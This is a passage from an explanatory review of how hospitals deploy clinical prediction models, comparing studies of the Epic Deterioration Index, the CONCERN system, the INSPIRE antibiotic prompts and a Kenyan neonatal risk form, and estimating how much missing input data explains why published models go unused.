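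Smaller hospitals can share the cost by belonging to a larger group. Seven months after Sepsis Watch launched at Duke's main hospital, it was running in the emergency departments of two community hospitals in the same system. Such sharing may be one reason hospitals in larger systems use predictive models far more often than independent hospitals do. An independent hospital's best source for a model that uses more features is probably its EHR vendor, which can build the connections once for many customers, as Dedalus did in Germany. The hospital then depends on the vendor's choice of models and still has to check that they work on its own patients.

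Before building connections to bring extra inputs into a model, a hospital can compare models with and without those inputs on its own stored data, filtered by when each item was stored. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a comparison of this kind for intensive-care patients. Adding radiology reports and ECG measurements from the first six hours did not measurably improve predictions of death within 30 days. A hospital that got the same result could decide not to build those two connections and spend the money on something else.

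## Are available features enough for a tool to be adopted and to help patients?

The Epic Deterioration Index, the ward early warning score built into Epic's software, calculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes from 31 items that an Epic hospital already records, such as vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments. Hospitals in New Jersey, California and Minnesota have each studied its effects after introducing it. If available inputs were enough to make a tool helpful, all three should have seen a benefit.

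### One index at three health systems

The largest study, in the journal NEJM AI, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced automatic alerts. The alerts went to rapid response teams, the critical-care staff who go to patients outside intensive care. The share of high-risk stays in which staff called one of these teams rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

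The hospitals spent several years piloting the tool, refining its alerts and training staff, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the pilot team first had to correct oversensitive alerts. The team also chose to alert the rapid response team instead of the patient's own doctor or nurse. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, explains that a score above 60 sends a message to the rapid response team's phones. The software withholds the message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

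The study compared patients before and after the change, so anything else that changed over the same period could have contributed to the fall in deaths. For example, the health system was still completing its move to Epic's software in 2024. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill to begin with. The adjusted fall means roughly three fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, compared with 4.5 in the raw figures.

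The researchers credit the combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages, but their comparison can't separate their effects. It also doesn't prove Pennic's claim that earlier bedside assessment prevents unnecessary transfers to intensive care.

At Stanford, a deterioration score of 65 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, with instructions to meet and work through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients whose scores just reached 65 with those just below it. This method, called regression discontinuity, is more convincing than a comparison over time because the two groups should be almost identical except for the alert. The share of patients with an escalation (a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive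 care or a cardiac arrest) was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold than just below it.

The uncertainty range was 0.8 to 20.1 percentage points, so the benefit could be tiny or very large. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold on four wards. An Epic spokesperson cited the result as a 10% reduction in *Epic deterioration index falls short* (Becker's Hospital Review), which confuses percentage points with a relative reduction.

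The Stanford study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome that the alert should prevent, while the New Jersey study treated it as the response that the alert should produce. A hospital therefore can't judge a tool by the number of calls unless it has decided beforehand whether the tool should prevent calls or prompt them.

A Minnesota hospital displayed the index as coloured icons on the patient list of a 30-bed intermediate care unit, and expected the charge nurse to examine the patient when a high-risk icon appeared. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) compared 156 high-risk patients from the 111 days before the change with 145 from the 111 days after. Staff did not act significantly sooner after the change, and 13.1% of patients died, compared with 10.3% before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nurses documented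 seeing the alert in only 18.6% of cases.

| Place | Who got the alert | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 11 hospitals | Rapid response team, by phone | Before and after | Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% |
| Stanford, 4 wards | Nurse and doctor, with a checklist | Scores just above and just below 65 | Escalations 10.4 points lower |
| Minnesota, 1 unit | Nobody directly, only an icon on a list | Before and after | No significant difference |

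All three places had the inputs, so missing features can't explain why only two reported a benefit. Direct alerts may not explain it either. Most of the Minnesota nurses said they would have preferred alerts that interrupt them, but clinicians in that unit had typically acted six to eight hours before the alert, so it had little to add however the hospital displayed it. The Minnesota study was also small, and by a rough calculation its death rates are compatible with anything from 4.5 percentage points fewer deaths to 10 points more, so it can't rule out a benefit as large as New Jersey's.

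The size of the benefit also doesn't seem to depend on exceptional accuracy. Edelson and colleagues found that Epic's index ranked patients slightly less well than NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand. In a local test at Stanford's threshold, only about a fifth of the alerts were right, and the index caught only about a fifth of the patients who deteriorated. None of these studies tested whether NEWS with the same messages and checklists would have done as well.

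### Making nurses' concern visible

The CONCERN system also uses data hospitals already have, estimating risk from how often nurses take readings and write comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that other staff rarely look at these entries, so a nurse's concern can go unnoticed.

*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use CONCERN or continue as usual. According to NEJM Journal Watch, which gives results for about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients in units with CONCERN died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter in the units with CONCERN.

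This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after study because both groups of units ran at the same time. But a fall of about 40% in deaths is surprisingly large for a tool that only passes on information. Randomizing 74 units also gives less protection against chance differences than randomizing 60,000 patients, since one unit may treat much sicker people than another. Repeating the trial in hospitals that had no part in developing CONCERN would show whether the effect is that large.

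The nurses' entries were already in the record before the trial, and the comparison units had entries too, but no score. If the result holds up, the benefit came from turning those entries into a score and showing it to the whole care team. The existing entries were still essential, because CONCERN would have been much harder to run if nurses had needed to fill in a new form about how worried they were.

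### A prompt at the moment of prescribing

Doctors treating an infection usually have to choose the first antibiotic before the laboratory identifies the bacteria. Many choose an extended-spectrum drug, which works against more kinds of bacteria, in case the infection is resistant to standard drugs. Overusing extended-spectrum drugs encourages further resistance. The INSPIRE trials tested whether an estimate of the risk of resistance, based on the patient's record, could replace the missing laboratory result.

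In the *INSPIRE-ASP Pneumonia Trial*, the software activated only when a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic during the first three days of a hospital stay. It used a formula built on data from 140 hospitals to estimate the patient's risk of a resistant infection, and recommended a standard drug if the risk was below 10%. The researchers randomly assigned 59 hospitals either to use these prompts or to continue with ordinary education and coaching. The *INSPIRE-ASP UTI Trial* tested the same approach for urinary tract infections, and the *INSPIRE Trial* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2025) extended it to abdominal and skin infections in 92 hospitals.

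In all four trials, days of extended-spectrum treatment fell relative to hospitals without prompts, by 28% for pneumonia, 17% for urinary tract infections, 28% for skin infections and 35% for abdominal infections. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (2026) looked separately at patients with cancer, a group that doctors might be especially reluctant to give a narrower drug. Its conference abstract reports a 27% reduction among 36,861 such patients, with no observed difference in safety.

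These are large randomized trials, but their main outcome was what doctors prescribed. They don't show that patients recovered faster or that resistance became less common. The hospitals with prompts also gave prescribers feedback on how they had responded, which may have contributed to the change. No hospital tried a prompt without the risk estimate. A plain reminder that most patients don't need an extended-spectrum drug might have had much of the same effect, in which case less of the change would be due to the prediction model.

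INSPIRE's advantage over Minnesota's icons was that its prompt appeared while the doctor was making the decision it concerned, and included an alternative that the doctor could order straight away. Staff can learn from a deterioration score that something may be wrong, but they still have to find out what it is.

### When a routine input still takes staff time

Epic's software collects the index's 31 inputs without any extra typing, but in a hospital that keeps paper records, someone has to write each one down. In *Usability and Workflow Integration of a Machine Learning–Derived Neonatal Risk Predictor*, Nyatuka, Macharia and colleagues (2026) studied a 21-item paper form at three Kenyan health facilities. The items came from a machine-learning model that predicts newborn deaths and had an AUROC above 0.80 in earlier research. They covered the mother, the pregnancy, the delivery and the baby's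 condition, all of which maternity staff would ordinarily assess.

Staff filled in the form for 400 newborns between August and November 2025, on the day of birth and again the next day. The researchers then surveyed ten nurses and midwives. Eight agreed that the form helped identify high-risk babies early, but four said it added to their paperwork when many patients needed care. Three worried that it repeated information on existing forms. The heads of all three units blamed staff shortages for the burden, and two mentioned having to keep parallel records.

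Staff complained about the form even though they did not use it very often. The busiest facility recorded 200 babies in four months, or fewer than two a day. But births are not evenly spaced, and the form can be hard to fit in when several women are in labour at once. Nyatuka and colleagues suggest that even 30 extra seconds per baby could be too much on a busy shift, although they did not time anyone.

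The favourable answers also warrant caution. Fewer than a quarter of the three facilities' 43 neonatal staff took part, and the research team asked the questions in person, which may have discouraged criticism. The study did not measure the form's accuracy or check whether any baby received different care because of it.

All 21 items on this list could fairly be called routine for a model that reads them from an electronic record, but here a nurse has to copy them. Nyatuka and colleagues suggest building the items into the existing delivery register and offering a shorter checklist for busy shifts. The shorter checklist would be a restricted model, and its developers would need to measure how much accuracy it loses.

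### From a score to a treated patient

A hospital can have every input and calculate every score without knowing whether the model affected anyone's care. In *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide the path from score to patient outcome into steps. (This is not the Yang team that wrote about clinical judgment.) First, a clinician has to consider the model's recommendation. The clinician then decides whether to follow it, the patient has to receive the chosen treatment, and the treatment has to work.

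Hospital databases normally record the treatment and the outcome, but often not the steps that led to them. Suppose a model recommends antibiotics for 100 patients and 80 of them get antibiotics. Compliance may be lower than 80%, because doctors may have prescribed some or all of those courses without looking at the recommendation. The database also may not show whether the other 20 patients' doctors ignored the recommendation, considered it and rejected it for a good reason, or ordered a drug that never reached the patient.

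A stored score isn't enough evidence that a clinician used the tool, because the software can save a score that nobody saw. A record that the score appeared on a screen is only slightly better. Yang and colleagues would accept a record that the clinician reviewed the recommendation before making the final decision, even if the clinician kept to the original plan. They recommend that hospitals also record the intended treatment, whether the patient received it and the reason for any departure from the recommendation.

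Counts of alerts also don't show whether a tool helps patients. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, reports that its deterioration tool generated 3,966 notifications during 1,437 hospital stays. This shows that the tool was receiving data and sending notifications. To find out whether patients benefited, Duke would need to know what the nurses did next and what would have happened without the notifications.

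How much a tool helps patients depends on which recommendations clinicians follow, as well as how many. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a model recommends treatment for everyone in two equally large groups of patients. Treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in one group and does nothing in the other. If clinicians follow 90% of recommendations in the first group and 50% in the second, they prevent nine bad outcomes per 100 patients across the two groups. If they do the reverse, they prevent only five, although they follow 70% of all recommendations in both cases.

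Some hospitals assign people to each step. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, describes a programme at the health care organization Kaiser Permanente in which specially trained nurses monitor the alerts remotely. They review the patient's chart and, if necessary, contact a rapid response nurse, who decides on the next steps with the bedside team. This takes far more staff than displaying an icon, but makes alerts less likely to go unseen.

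The following invented example shows how much of a tool's potential benefit can be lost between obtaining its inputs and improving patients' outcomes. It starts with 1,000 patients who will die unless they are treated earlier.

| Step (invented example) | Share who pass | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs are available in time | 95% | 950 |
| The model flags the patient | 80% | 760 |
| Somebody sees the alert in time | 50% | 380 |
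| The alert changes the decision | 50% | 190 |
| The patient gets the treatment | 80% | 152 |
| The treatment prevents the death | 10% | 15 |

Supplying the missing inputs for the last 5% of patients would save about one more life. Making sure somebody sees every alert would save another 15. Availability matters more for a model that needs an uncommon test. If only 40% of patients had the inputs in time, the hospital would save about six people, and raising that share to 95% would save nine more.

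### Other reasons a model can go unused

Many models would have no users even if every hospital could supply their features, because a clinic needs perhaps one model for each outcome and researchers have published many more. Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, note that researchers have published more than 900 models to support decisions about breast cancer, including over 400 that predict death and over 200 that predict recurrence. They advise researchers to compare and update existing models before building another.

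Some models don't inform any decision. *Making Machine Learning Models Clinically Useful* (Nigam Shah, Arnold Milstein and Steven Bagley, 2019), an early statement of this problem, argues that a model's usefulness depends on its accuracy, the action it leads to, and that action's benefits and costs. An accurate prediction of death does little to help a doctor who has already started every treatment that might work. Collins and colleagues want developers to involve clinicians and patients from the start, partly to find out whether anyone needs the model.

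Lack of external validation is a good reason not to use a model, but it doesn't always stop hospitals from using one. Most of the models that Arshi and colleagues found in use had not been externally validated after publication, and Epic's first sepsis model was widely used before outside researchers tested it. Validation may matter more to a hospital choosing an unfamiliar model from a journal than to one switching on a feature of software it already owns.

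Poor fit with staff's work and high costs are harder to separate from the problem of feature availability. Collins and colleagues list the burden on clinicians and the difficulty of connecting different software among the barriers. Both can be feature problems, since a nurse may have to type in six values when the tool isn't connected to the software that holds them.

A hospital also needs a reason to keep paying for a tool. In the NEJM AI Grand Rounds interview *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*, Saria argues that a strong result on stored data is only a starting point, and that whether a tool reaches patients depends on live validation, fit with clinicians' work, monitoring and financial sustainability. She also observes that health care AI increasingly transcribes conversations and supports billing, while comparatively few tools directly help clinicians care for patients.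 Saria has a commercial interest as the founder of Bayesian Health, which sells clinical AI, but her observation fits the idea that hospitals buy what saves them time or money.

TriVerity needed regulatory clearance before its manufacturer could sell it in the United States. Regulation is a less obvious barrier for a model that a hospital builds for its own patients, but hospitals have their own approval processes, such as the cybersecurity checks that delayed Wisconsin's opioid screener.

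Finally, Deng and colleagues point out that some models were built with no plan to deploy them. Such a model may rely on unavailable features, but they aren't why it goes unused, and replacing them wouldn't lead anyone to use it.

### How much of the gap comes from features?

Nobody has measured this directly, but figures from earlier reviews allow a rough calculation. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 published models have inputs that aren't available in time, matching the 40% that Ramadan and colleagues found using billing codes from the same stay. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 models run live, matching the 2% in Berkhout and colleagues' intensive-care review, and that all the inputs to those 20 are available in time.

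| Invented example | Models | Running live |
|---|---|---|
| Some inputs unavailable | 400 | 0 |
| All inputs available | 600 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 |

Suppose somebody fixed the inputs of all 400 models, and these models then went live at the same rate as the other 600. That rate is 3.3% (20 of 600), so about 13 more models would run live. The number of live models would rise by two-thirds, but 967 of the original 980 unused models would still be unused, so by this measure features account for only about 1% of the gap.

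The answer changes if the other obstacles are removed first. If every model had a clear purpose, a willing hospital, enough money and good validation, the 600 models with available inputs could all run, but the other 400 would still fail for lack of inputs. Missing features would then account for 40% of the original models, or about 41% of the gap. Neither order gives a more correct figure, because most unused models probably face several obstacles, any one of which would be enough to stop them.

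The 40% figure is uncertain because it comes from studies of a single database, and the review of pancreatitis models found about half that share. Both reviews covered only particular kinds of unavailability, so they could also have missed inputs that hospitals record late, in another format or not at all.

An overall percentage would be of limited use to a developer anyway, because feature availability matters much more for some types of model than for others. A hospital without TriVerity's instrument can't run the TriVerity classifier, however keen the staff are. An Epic hospital that wants to use the Deterioration Index has the inputs from the first day, but it still has to work out who should receive the alert, what that person should do and which patients staff would otherwise have overlooked.
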